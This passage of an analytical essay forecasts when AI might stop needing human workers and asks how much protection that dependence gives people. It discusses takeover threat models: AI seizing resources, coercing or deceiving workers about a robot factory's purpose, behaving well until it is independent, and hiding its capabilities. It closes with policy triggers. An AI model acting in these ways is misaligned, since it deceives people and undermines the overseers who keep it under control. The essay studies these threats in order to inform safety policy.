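| One halving a year | 15 | 2041 |
| One halving every two years | 30 | 2056 |

The starting headcount has little effect on the forecast date. With 6 million people instead of 30 million, it would take about 12.5 halvings to reach 1,000, and with 100 million about 16.6. At one halving a year, a 17-fold error in the headcount therefore changes the date by only about four years. The halving rate matters far more, so a rough count repeated every year with the same method would be more useful than one very careful count.

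Ordinary economic growth gives little support for any of these rates. When output per worker grows by 2% a year, the labour needed for a fixed amount of output halves about every 35 years. Reaching 1,000 people by Lee's median date would require a halving about every three years, roughly ten times as fast. Both forecasters predict a large break with the past but disagree about its size.

A fall in the number of people needed per AI would also be hard to see from the size of the workforce, because the AI population is growing. If that number halved every year while the number of AIs doubled, the workforce would stay the same size. The measurement therefore has to hold the AI population fixed. Even then, the trend could flatten as the workforce approached the number of sites where somebody has to be present. And a number that keeps halving never reaches zero, so the method can estimate when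 AI will need only a small workforce, but not when it will be fully self-sufficient.

Lee accepted one kind of extrapolation. Cotra asked him to imagine that everyone agreed robot bodies were as good as human ones, and that production was doubling every year, from 1,000 to 2,000 to 4,000. He agreed that such growth and the falling costs that come with it are quite predictable once the growth has started. At that pace, yearly production would go from 1,000 to 100 million in about 17 years. He didn't think the same was true of repairs, and he and Cotra disagreed about whether today's humanoids are good enough for the trend to have begun.

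Forecasters of automated coding have at least some data to extrapolate. The AI Futures Project forecasts when the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Its favoured method starts with "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up those engineers, and assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. One of its forecasters, identified in the update as Daniel, estimates a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a final uplift of 20. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives a date of about May 2028.

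The inputs to this calculation are uncertain. Daniel's lower bound for today's uplift is 1.04, based on a study by METR, and starting there would add nearly two years to the forecast. Anthropic's surveys of its employees suggest an earlier date, with reported uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Taken at face value, that is a doubling about every two months and would have put automated coding in roughly September 2026, which did not happen. The AI Futures Project had reason to discount the surveys, because employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them and the latest model was unusually good for its date.

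The group's two other methods extrapolate AI companies' revenue and the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. All three methods gave Daniel roughly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker support than it looks because the same person chose the parameters for all three. The group acknowledges that it may have unconsciously favoured its existing views, though its forecasters mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing parameters.

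### Comparing with earlier technologies

Lee relies mainly on reference classes. His strongest example after the delivery robots is self-driving cars. Waymo's technology now works, but he expects it to take years more before most taxis are driverless, because Waymo has to build factories and get regulators' approval. He allows 10 to 20 years for mass production of humanoid robots, so if a good prototype appeared in, say, 2035, the robots would be everywhere between 2045 and 2055. Lee's median of 2076 suggests that he expects the prototype much later, or that he expects some jobs to resist automation long after robots are common.

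Choosing a reference class is difficult. Self-driving cars share the road with people who never agreed to take part, so they have to be extremely safe before they can be widely used. A chip factory or a mine could put robots behind a fence and accept more accidents. But driving is only one job, and repairs at a chip factory are more varied.

Software is a very different reference class. In January 2026, Cotra predicted the length of software task, measured in human expert time, that AI could complete about half the time by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with an 80% chance of 40 hours or less. In February, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a new Anthropic model, with a range of 5 to 66 hours. With ten months of the year left, Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that her prediction had been much too conservative and raised her guess to over 100 hours.

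A careful forecaster's predictions about software proved too slow within weeks, while Lee's predictions about delivery robots had proved too fast over six years. It makes sense to use software as the reference class for automated research, and physical technologies as the reference class for robots and roll-out. However, if AI helps to design and build robots, the physical reference class could be too pessimistic.

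The AI Futures Project graded its scenario *AI 2027* and found that real progress had been about 70 to 90% as fast as the scenario described. The group also used a model whose median date for superhuman coding was December 2028. Eli, one of its forecasters, had moved his own estimate to 2030 to allow for unknown mistakes in the model, and he now thinks 2030 looks closer to right. Anyone who builds a chain or extrapolates a trend to forecast self-sufficiency should probably make a similar allowance.

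### How much AI research was automated by late 2026

The first step in Cotra's chain has the best data, because AI companies have begun to publish measurements of it. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports Anthropic's figures, which use Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5. By August, Claude was doing 26% of the company's AI research and development at level 4, where AI does most of a task and a person supervises. It did none of the measured work at level 5, where no human is involved. *Research acceleration* (2026), published by OpenAI in November, estimates how often OpenAI's agents complete research tasks on their own. iXBT's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), a Russian news report, gives the share of code changes at Google DeepMind that people hand over entirely to an agent.

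| Measure | Earlier in 2026 | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: research and development led by AI | Under 1% (February) | 26% (August) |
| OpenAI: success on tasks of 2–4 human hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| OpenAI: success on tasks of 4–8 human hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
| Google DeepMind: code changes handed over completely | 7.5% (April) | 11.9% (September) |

All these shares rose quickly, but they don't measure how fast AI itself is improving. Google DeepMind concluded from a survey of 12 senior staff that there was no significant overall speed-up in its research. Its index of model quality rose 30% faster after April 2026 (0.118 points a month, up from 0.091), but the difference could be due to chance. OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year on a similar index since August 2025, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких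 исследовательских задач* (2026), while Epoch AI's estimate for leading models in general is 14. Anthropic reported the largest effect. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) quotes its August assessment that AI has made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

Arithmetic explains much of the difference between the rising shares and the modest speed-ups. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. Where 88% of changes still need a person's input, as at Google DeepMind, the limit is about 1.14 times the usual speed. These limits are rough, since AI also speeds up work that people lead, but they mean that acceleration could stay small for a long time and then rise steeply as the last human tasks disappeared. By this formula, research could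 go twice as fast at 50% automation and 20 times as fast at 95%.

People still do some of the most important tasks. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the core ideas they named behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. Some of those who worked on the initial training of GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said that the main idea was human but worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

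Google DeepMind also relies on people to choose research directions, design experiments and diagnose problems in training, according to iXBT. Infobae reports that some OpenAI researchers said the company's agents still lack research taste, though one had no confidence that people would stay ahead in ideas for long. By both companies' accounts, AI is much better at carrying out research than at choosing what to research.

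One of OpenAI's survey questions comes close to measuring research parity. OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. At parity, they would rather lose everyone on the team than lose the AI. They are less than 40% of the way to parity, because a team that had to shrink would keep its best people.

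Researchers choose which tasks to give to agents, and OpenAI warns that changes in those choices may explain part of the measured improvement. These changes could bias the results in either direction, since people might avoid tasks that agents do badly or try harder tasks as agents improve. People also intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, according to OpenAI's September report.

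Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that such data undermine forecasts based on benchmarks. Naam says the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict. The gap is also large at a 50% success rate. In February, the best model could do about half of METR's 12-hour tasks, but in October OpenAI's agents still failed at slightly more than half of real tasks that take two to four hours.

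Greenblatt had already noticed this problem. In the spring, he estimated that the length of task AI could manage was two or three times shorter on typical work inside AI companies than on METR's tests. He put it at about 20 times longer than on those tests for large programming jobs that an AI can check easily and that need few new ideas. The same models could therefore manage tasks 40 to 60 times longer on one kind of work than on the other. Naam is right that a benchmark should not set the date for automated research by itself. His evidence is less damaging to Greenblatt's forecast, because Greenblatt expected poor judgement to hold AI back on this kind of work.

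Progress could also become sudden. Cotra points out that year-long projects are usually collections of shorter tasks that different people can do. Once AI can reliably do about 80 hours of work, AI managers might divide a project of any size among AI workers. She doubts this would fully work, because dividing up a six-month project precisely enough could itself take two months. If she is wrong, success on tasks of a few hours would be a poor guide to how far away automated research is.

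Specialists at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind told the consultancy Gladstone AI in October that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors, would begin within 3 to 12 months unless governments slowed it down. *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) reports that the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in late November that self-improvement was driving the recent leap in its models. Those models include Argon, but in October the company had attributed Argon's strong results to more investment and computing power. Mathur's account of the interview includes no measurement that would show what drove the gains. OpenAI has a later target of March 2028 for an automated researcher that works under human supervision.

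The published measurements fit Cotra's dates better than they fit the 3-to-12-month forecast. They support her view that research adequacy is close and give no reason to move the date for research parity far from 2030. They also make it very likely that AI research will not be fully automated by the end of 2026. In January, Cotra gave full automation by then only a 10% chance, so its absence would be very weak evidence against her forecast.

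### How the wording changes the answer

In a 2023 survey by AI Impacts, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2116 for machines that could do the same for every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so the second date should not be later than the first. The researchers also gave different answers depending on whether the survey asked for the chance of an event by a certain year or the year by which it had a certain chance. The survey is now too old to use as a forecast, but a question about self-sufficient AI could easily have the same problem. Asking forecasters for both a chance and a year would show whether their answers were consistent.

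Stricter wording doesn't always change a forecast much. Greenblatt gives a 30% chance that AI research will reach parity by the end of 2028, and 26% for the much stricter condition that losing all the human researchers would slow progress by only about 5%. A difference this small indicates that the forecaster expects AI to move quickly from the first condition to the second if it reaches the first.

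Assumptions about policy are a larger source of confusion. The AI Futures Project now forecasts what would happen if AI developed as fast as is technically feasible. It admits that its earlier forecasts were unclear about this, and that some of its members had assumed no slowdown while its documents implied the opposite. Greenblatt includes ordinary regulation but mostly leaves out aggressive attempts to slow AI down. Cotra and Lee didn't specify what policy they assumed.

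A forecast's assumption about whether AI development will be deliberately slowed matters more now that a slowdown is under discussion. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic expects its figures to shift if AI developers coordinate on a slower pace, as its chief executive has proposed. Suppose a forecaster gives self-sufficiency a 50% chance by 2036 without a slowdown and 25% with one, and thinks a slowdown is 30% likely. The overall forecast is 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 25% = 42.5%. A government deciding whether to slow AI down needs the two separate figures, because the overall one already includes a guess about what the government will do.

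### What would change Cotra's and Lee's minds

In June, Collier asked both forecasters what they expected to see over the next two or three years. Cotra wanted one graph of how robot hands were improving and another of the number of humanoids that factories were making. She also wanted to know whether someone could build an excellent hand for $100 million, which would show whether the obstacle was knowledge or profit. She would move her forecast for robots later if general-purpose robot software stagnated, or if automation of any kind failed to take over more of the AI production stack.

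Lee said he would watch how many humanoid robots there were, what they could do, and especially how much they cost and how easy they were to repair. A rapid rise in their numbers would be a sign that he was wrong, even if they weren't very good.

Only half a year has passed, but there is already some evidence on most of these points.

| Indicator | Evidence by December 2026 | Whose view it favours |
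|---|---|---|
| Number of humanoids | Shipments in the first half of the year were more than five times those of a year earlier | Cotra's, weakly |
| Cost | Average price down by about a fifth in a year | Cotra's, weakly |
| Robot software | New methods clearly beat those of 2025, and a robot hand can strike a match | Cotra's |
| Hands | No long-term record of progress, and one new hand is specified for only a million empty grasps | Unclear |
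| Repairs | Manufacturers publish no figures | Unknown |
| Humanoids taking over ordinary jobs | Very few in regular factory work | Lee's |
| Automation of the whole stack | Trials in data centres, but no map of who does what | Unknown |

Read literally, Lee's condition about a rapid rise in robot numbers has already come true. But he probably had in mind robots that employers buy because they are useful, and most customers so far have bought them for other reasons. Denain and Rivière therefore distrust the trend, but they don't dismiss it, because humanoid production is growing faster than that of many products at a similar stage and manufacturers haven't yet invested much in automating production. A better indicator would count only humanoids that do paid work, and forecasters would decide in advance how many should change their minds.

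Bayes' rule gives a way to decide how much such evidence should matter:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if progress is fast ÷ chance of it if progress is slow)

Suppose a forecaster gives Cotra's fast path a 30% chance of being right, and judges this year's shipments to be 1.5 times as likely on that path as on Lee's slow one. The shipments then raise the odds from 0.43 to 0.64, which is a probability of 39%. A published record of humanoids working for a year with few repairs might be ten times as likely on the fast path, and would raise the 30% to 81%. Repair records are therefore the most informative measurement on Lee's list, but manufacturers don't publish them.

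### The biological route

Cotra treats tiny biological or molecular machines as a second route to self-sufficiency. She imagines superintelligent AIs in a data centre directing people and robots in laboratory research until they create partly biological machines that can copy themselves. These AIs might never need millions of humanoid robots. She finds it hard to give this route a very low probability.

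Lee thought this route might take decades. The estimate depends on how quickly AIs far more intelligent than the best human scientists could discover something radically new. People disagree about this, and nobody has direct evidence because no such AI exists.

In one of his arguments against robots, Lee compares them to aircraft, which outperform birds in some ways, although no engineer could build a machine that matches a bird's energy efficiency and lands on a branch. He suggests that human hands may have a similar advantage because living cells, unlike steel, can heal. If so, AIs might need partly biological machines to replace people completely, and the robot route would take longer than a count of humanoids suggests.

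A forecast can keep the two routes separate and combine them at the end:

P(either route) = P(robots) + P(no success with robots) × P(biology, given no success with robots)

If someone gives robots a 45% chance of making AI self-sufficient within ten years, and biology a 5% chance in the remaining cases, the total is about 48%. If someone gives robots only a 5% chance within 20 years, the same 5% for biology nearly doubles the total, to almost 10%. The biological route therefore changes the forecast most for people who are sceptical about robots. None of the indicators on robots, repairs or supporting workers would give warning of it. Both routes would become more likely if AI automated scientific research.

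## Judging how much protection AI's need for people gives

The date of self-sufficiency matters for safety only if AI's need for people protects them until then. Dependence may not provide that protection. In 1863 Samuel Butler predicted that machines would treat people kindly because they would depend on us as much as we depend on "the lower animals". But human dependence on animals has produced an enormous population of livestock, as a reply to the essay *The AI Apocalypse Myth* points out.

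### The case that dependence restrains AI

In the essay that calls this dependence a "silicon leash", dnhkng expects AI to need the human chip industry for at least 10 to 20 years. An AI that took control by force would lose the engineers' tacit knowledge and risk sabotage. It would also need a healthy economy, because the companies that make specialised chemicals for chip factories also sell to carmakers and phone companies, and might close without them. If this is right, AI has a reason to keep far more people fairly prosperous than those who work on chips. However, the estimate of 10 to 20 years reflects how long people take to build factories and qualify suppliers, and a much more capable AI, of the kind Cotra expects, might be quicker.

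AI Impacts adds that an AI couldn't be confident of surviving alone unless it had practised everything first, and people would notice it practising chipmaking more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. But they might not object, since companies want AI to run factories. It could practise openly while customers paid for the results.

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, studied how AI might cause human extinction through nuclear war, pathogens or climate change. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he lists four things AI would need: the objective of causing extinction, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and the ability to keep operating without human support. It would need to operate without support because a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave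 more than 800,000 alive, and AI would have to kill the survivors after society had collapsed.

Vermeer's argument covers only complete human extinction. Even if AI needed 50 million people, they would be only about 0.6% of the world's population. If an AI could choose who survived, its dependence on people would give it no reason to spare the rest.

Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, makes a more formal case for restraint. In one of his models, a selfish AI that nobody can punish wants the zinc that people produce. It can seize everything this year, after which people produce much less, or it can take a smaller amount every year, like a tax. It prefers the tax if

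δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

Here S is what the AI gets by seizing everything in the first year, s is what it gets in each later year, and T is the yearly tax. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is how much the AI values zinc next year compared with zinc now. If S is 100, s is 10 and T is 30, the AI chooses the tax when δ is at least 0.78. Thompson expects an AI to be patient because it can make backups of itself and has no natural lifespan.

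The result depends on s staying low. If robots could run the seized mines well enough to raise s to 25, δ would have to be at least 0.93. Once s rises above 30, the AI does better by seizing everything, however patient it is. Thompson suggests that people could offer a self-sufficient AI something in return for limiting the harm it does, but it would have to be something the AI wanted.

People might not be free even when the model predicts that the AI would show restraint. Thompson accepts that the AI might enslave them, and argues that it would then give them food, healthcare and education to the extent that these increased their output.

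### Power without independence

Cotra accepts that an AI could hold power while people still did the physical work. This is plausible, since human dictators have always depended on workers such as farmers and electricians. A ruler that depends on workers has a reason to keep them alive, but much less reason to let them govern.

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, uses bargaining theory to explain how people could be necessary and still end up worse off. What each side can secure in a bargain depends on what would happen to it if the two sides failed to agree. If AI could then outbid people for land and energy, they might accept terms that left them poorer than they were before AI existed. In Mohseni's model, an AI that doesn't care about people will accept terms that keep them above their old standard of living only if

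x < (1 − θ) + γ

where x is the share of resources people need to maintain that standard. θ is the AI's productivity without human help, as a fraction of its productivity with it, and γ is the damage people could do to the AI if bargaining failed, as a fraction of its full output.

Suppose an AI would lose 30% of its productivity without people, and people couldn't damage it. It would give up a share of the resources to keep their help only if that share was below 30%. If people needed 20%, a deal could satisfy both sides, provided 20% was also enough to keep them working. If they needed 40%, no such deal would exist unless they could also do damage worth more than 10% of the AI's output. The AI's raw ability doesn't affect whether a deal is possible, because greater ability increases its output with and without people in the same proportion.

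An AI could depend on people completely and still leave them worse off, even if a better deal were possible. With enough bargaining power, it would pay them only what kept them working, which could be less than they had before.

Mohseni's more pessimistic conclusions about independent AI assume that the AI would have a use for whatever people own. If limited resources could satisfy the AI, or if it could get what it wanted without taking anything from people, its independence would not by itself make people worse off. Mohseni accepts both exceptions but considers it a serious possibility that AI would have open-ended goals.

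Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming that AIs think about human welfare. They model families of AI systems that compete to spread. Systems in the same family share software and infrastructure, so one failure can disable many of them, and people help to restore them. If people favour systems that have helped them, helpful behaviour can spread. If people restore every system alike, helping sets a system back and gives it no advantage over the others.

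Most of the people AI depends on can't choose which AI they support, which is a problem for the dependence argument. A technician who replaces a failed part in a data centre, or a line crew that restores its power, helps every AI system running there. Only the companies and customers that select models could make that choice. Lo and Zhao also point out that judging AI behaviour takes effort while everyone shares the benefit, so people may stop doing it.

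One of the model's results supports Butler. In the model, AIs can't drive humanity to extinction if they can't recover from failures by themselves. As the human population shrinks, it restores fewer AIs, so they do less harm. This protection disappears if AIs learn to restore themselves.

### Building independence first

An AI that depends on people also has a reason to stop depending on them. It could pay for the help it needs. AI agents can already hire people for simple jobs, and Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined* lists quickly generating wealth, for the AI or for human allies, among the powers a much more capable AI might have. Deceiving workers could be just as simple, because they could know they were building a robot factory and be misled only about its purpose.

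Force would work less well on experts. Watching an engineer doesn't reveal why she suspects that something is wrong with a batch of chips, as dnhkng observes, and an overseer might not be able to tell sabotage from bad luck. AI-directed labour would weaken this protection, because an AI that knew every step of a repair could check whether a worker had followed its instructions. Better guidance for newcomers would therefore both reduce AI's need for experts and make coercion easier.

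AI Impacts replies that it would be much harder to enslave or persuade everyone with the relevant skills than a small, selected group. That is a good reason to doubt that a sudden takeover would succeed, but an AI that had years could deal with one industry at a time.

An AI might not have to persuade people to make it self-sufficient. *AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, expects great pressure to build a robot economy run by superintelligent AI, because whoever did so first would gain huge economic and military advantages, according to Luisa Rodriguez's summary of an interview with him. Companies and governments would then make the AI independent of people for their own reasons. An AI with hostile aims would only have to behave well until they had finished, so good behaviour while it still needed people would be weak evidence of how it would behave afterwards.

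An AI's promises would not solve this problem. Mohseni explains that an AI whose power is growing can't credibly commit to today's terms, since it could break them once it was stronger. People might then halt AI development even when a binding agreement would have left both sides better off. If AIs expected people to halt any system known to be highly capable, even a well-meaning AI might hide its abilities.

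All of this assumes that the AI cares about the distant future. AI Impacts considers this uncertain, and says that without long-term goals an AI would have less reason to protect its supply of chips or to seek power. Some researchers want to train AIs to care only about the short term, so that they have less reason to seek power. Thompson warns that this could backfire, because in his model an impatient AI that is already powerful seizes everything immediately.

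### How many workers, and which ones

In her debate with Lee, Cotra said that whether AI needs a million people, 100,000, 10,000 or 1,000 really matters for judging the threat. For example, if one adult in 100,000 would knowingly work for an AI that had seized power, it would have around 60,000 volunteers from the world's roughly six billion adults. That is plenty if it needs 10,000 people but far too few if it needs a million. A smaller workforce is also easier to coerce, because somebody or something has to watch each worker.

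The same calculation shows that the skills an AI needs can matter as much as the number of people it needs. If only 20,000 people in the world could do an essential job, the expected number of volunteers among them would be 0.2. An AI that needed 50 of them would probably have to deceive or force nearly all 50.

The right headcount for judging this protection is the minimum workforce needed to sustain the smallest AI population that could hold on to power. That could be far fewer people than AI needs now, since an AI might accept having fewer copies of itself.

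A large workforce offers little protection if its members don't know who they are working for. Quartz miners can't tell which AI will run on the chips their quartz helps to make. If an AI secretly gained control of the companies that buy those chips, the miners would go on working for their usual wages, and the AI would not have to recruit or threaten any of them. Their ability to refuse to work would matter only once they learned what had happened.

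Workers also have to refuse together. If an AI could get by with 40% of its workforce, a strike would need more than 60% of the workers, and each would take a risk without knowing whether enough others would join. In this respect, a small workforce may give more protection than a large one, because five hundred engineers with one employer could agree on a plan much more easily than ten million people in dozens of countries, especially if AI ran the networks they used to communicate.

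Finally, a strike fails if other people can take over the work. Mohseni shows that if an AI can get the same help from any of several identical groups, each group gets only what it would have had without a deal, however badly the AI needs the help. Suppose two crews can each keep a power station running and the AI needs only one. Each crew would have to undercut the other, so neither could demand much unless they bargained together.

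The table applies these tests to three kinds of worker. The answers are judgements, not measurements.

| Workers | Know which AI they serve? | Could act together? | Could others replace them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power line crews | Rarely, since the grid serves everyone | Yes, within a region | With trained crews from elsewhere |
| Specialist lithography engineers | Rarely, since chips go to many customers | Yes, because they are few and share an employer | Not quickly |
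| Newcomers directed by AI | Only if the AI or someone else tells them | With difficulty, if the AI controls their communications | By almost anyone |

Once AI is good at directing people who are new to the work, it needs only those who accept its direction. Many might refuse, as Lee hoped, but hunger or threats could make many others accept.

### When people need AI more than it needs them

The outcome of a strike against AI would depend on whether people or AI systems could last longer without the other. Suppose AI systems could run for six months without human workers, but they also planned deliveries to cities, and shops would be empty within a week if that planning stopped. The workers would have to give in first, even though the AI systems could not keep running without them indefinitely. A forecaster who tracks AI's run-down time therefore also needs to know how long people could manage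 without AI.

In Thompson's bleakest model, the AI has only one chance to take what people produce. People protect themselves by producing no more than they need to live on, so the AI has little to steal and does better by paying in advance for more. This protection depends on people being able to support themselves without AI. If AI ran the farms, the electricity grid and the payment system, people might not be able to produce even that much on their own. The removal test could also measure this danger, by estimating how far the supply of food, power or medicine would fall if AI stopped working.

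People could lose their bargaining power without any AI trying to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and economies serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions can't function without human work. Workers receive around 60% of American GDP, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of it. If AI did most of the work, wages would fall as a share of income, consumers would have less influence over what companies produced, and strikes would put little pressure on employers. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would have less need to keep its citizens satisfied.

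People could come to rely on AI before it was good enough to justify that reliance. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and firms to stop investing in skills that AI seems likely to replace, which would leave fewer people able to take the work back. In the milder outcome, people remain rich but lose influence over the economy. In the harsher one, AI outbids them for land and energy until they struggle to meet basic needs.

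This argument doesn't require AIs to have hostile goals, so it is harder to dismiss than a takeover story. Its weakness is that no rich society has ever functioned without human labour, so nobody knows how much rich societies' good treatment of people depends on needing them to work. Pensioners in many democracies do quite well without being able to strike, because they vote and own property, but their countries still need other people's work.

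*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts like this one for assuming that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose influence. The criticism has some force as long as AI depends on human workers, because an economy that could no longer feed its chip engineers would soon run short of chips. It has less force against the milder outcome, in which the economy thrives.

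Most people could lose their bargaining power long before AI became self-sufficient. If AI production needed a million workers, the other eight billion people would gain no leverage from AI's dependence on that million. In an example Mohseni calculates, a small group that controls something AI needs stays better off than it was before AI until the AI is nearly independent, while everyone else has to start relying much earlier on the AI caring about them.

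### Fewer helpers for a human leader

A person who wanted to seize power could also benefit from needing fewer human helpers. Forethought's 2025 report *AI-enabled coups* examines how a small group might use AI to take over a country. In the past, anyone who tried this needed soldiers and officials, some of whom could refuse. AI systems that replaced these people and obeyed the leader would remove that obstacle.

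A leader who used AI to seize power wouldn't need the AI to be self-sufficient. Miners and chip engineers could go on working for wages, as most workers do after a coup. The protection depends on how many soldiers, police, officials and AI staff the leader can't do without. That number could fall to a handful while AI production still needed millions of people, so a forecast of self-sufficiency might give no warning of a coup.

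Here the danger doesn't depend on AI having goals of its own, and making AI more obedient could increase it. Mohseni makes the related point that if AI remains a tool, whoever controls it is the stronger party in the bargain, and other people's welfare depends on how much that person or group cares about them. Control of chips and data centres could restrain a hostile AI, but it would also give whoever controls them power over everyone who needed AI to live.

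A commenter on the Forethought report argues that a coup led by a human would make it very easy for AIs with hostile goals to seize power. The leader would have to trust AI to carry out the coup and couldn't easily use people to keep the AI under control. The commenter concedes that if the AIs handed power to the leader as instructed, this would be some evidence that they were obedient. But by then the leader would have removed many of the people who could have stopped disobedient AIs.

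## Setting policy triggers from the thresholds

AI's need for human labour can protect people only if somebody acts while that need exists. A policy trigger is a measured level at which a government or company has agreed in advance to do something specific, such as send in inspectors or stop building data centres. Cotra warns against waiting for an obviously self-sufficient AI population before putting safeguards in place. A trigger has to come well before the self-sufficiency threshold, because nobody may be able to tell when AI has crossed it.

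### From a level of concern to a trigger

Policymakers first need to choose which harm a trigger is meant to address, because different harms depend on different groups of people. They would track the minimum workforce the AI would need if they are worried that it could hold power with a few thousand coerced or willing helpers, and the number of soldiers and officials a human leader would need if they are worried about a coup.

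A trigger also needs a measure that changes before the harm occurs. A count of factories that run entirely without people would probably stay at zero until very late. The attributed workforce is easier to estimate than the minimum workforce, but it could grow during a building boom while the minimum workforce shrank.

The remaining steps are to allow for the time a response takes and to add a margin for error. If the number of workers halves at a steady rate, then

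trigger = level of concern × 2^(response time ÷ halving time) × error factor

Suppose that the level of concern is 10,000 supporting workers, the number halves every year, a response takes three years and the count may be wrong by a factor of three. The trigger is then 10,000 × 8 × 3 = 240,000. At that count, the true number could be as low as 80,000, which would halve three times to 10,000 by the time the response took effect.

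All these inputs are illustrative. The table changes one at a time.

| Change | Trigger |
|---|---|
| None | 240,000 |
| The level of concern is 1,000 workers | 24,000 |
| The number halves every six months | 1,920,000 |
| The number halves every two years | About 85,000 |
| A response takes one year | 60,000 |
| A response takes five years | 960,000 |
| The count is exact | 80,000 |
| The count may be wrong by a factor of ten | 800,000 |

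The halving time is probably the most dangerous input to get wrong, because it can change after the trigger is in place. Suppose a government set the trigger at 240,000 and the number then began to halve every six months. With an exact count, the number would reach 10,000 in about 2.3 years, and the response would be more than eight months late. If the true number was only 80,000 when the count reached the trigger, the response would be 18 months late.

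Something like this has already happened to another measure of AI progress. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines OpenAI's figures for loss, which measures how badly its models predict text they have not seen. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A trigger set 0.05 above a dangerous level of loss would have given over two years' warning at the old rate, but less than four months at the new one. It is therefore safest to set triggers using the shortest halving time that seems plausible, and to re-estimate it at every count.

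Response time starts when the number crosses the trigger, even if the figure hasn't been published yet. If a government counted once a year and took six months to publish, the latest figure could be 18 months old. Adding that delay to the three-year response would raise the trigger to about 679,000. Quarterly counts published within a month would lower it to about 302,000. A frequent count could therefore be more useful than a very precise one.

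### The cost of a false alarm

A trigger with a generous margin will often go off early. If the count of 240,000 were correct, the workforce would take about 4.6 years to reach 10,000, so a three-year response would finish 19 months before it was needed. If the true number were 720,000, the response would finish more than three years early. It is also quite possible that the workforce would level off above 10,000, since five people at one site for each of ASML's suppliers already came to 25,500.

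How much an early response costs depends on what it involves. An inspection of chip factories might cost millions of dollars, while a halt to new ones would disrupt an industry that planned to spend $725 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. A simple rule is to respond if

chance that the alarm is real × harm the response would prevent > cost of the response

A response that cost $50 billion and would prevent $2 trillion of harm would be worthwhile if the alarm had more than a 2.5% chance of being real. Human extinction is so large a harm that the same calculation seems to justify acting on almost any alarm. But the calculation treats each alarm separately, and companies and voters would soon stop cooperating with a trigger that kept giving false alarms.

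AI companies have some experience of losing ground to competitors by being cautious. OpenAI reports in *People must remain in control of the future* that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 to work on safety and security, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on the decision to hold back the company's Mythos model from February to June. Amodei thought Anthropic had probably lost a large part of a lead of several months as a result. Neither company quantified its loss.

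A national slowdown might reduce America's lead over China less than its opponents fear. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese AI is six or seven months behind American AI, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American work so closely. Chinese companies learn from American models and methods, so slower American progress would slow them somewhat too. ChinaTalk concludes that restricting American companies' computing power or their use of AI in research would use up part of the lead but probably not all of it.

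Preparing in advance limits the damage from a false alarm, because a government can wait longer before taking expensive measures. If it had already drafted the law and trained the inspectors, it might respond in one year instead of three, and the trigger could fall from 240,000 to 60,000. That would give it two more years to gather evidence. It would therefore be sensible to start preparing at 240,000 and act at 60,000.

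### The thresholds in use

Existing thresholds nearly all concern what AI software can do. Leading AI companies' safety frameworks name capabilities at which the companies will add safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. It treats self-improvement as critical if AI works as a superhuman research scientist, or if a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 has a level for AI that could do the work of any of the company's AI research teams at a similar cost. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in its May 2025 version, set a lower threshold: the ability to replace an entry-level researcher who works remotely.

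The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act. It names four risks that companies must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Companies that sign the code define their own levels of risk. Of these four risks, loss of control is the closest to self-sufficiency, but the code does not cover how many people an AI system would need to keep running.

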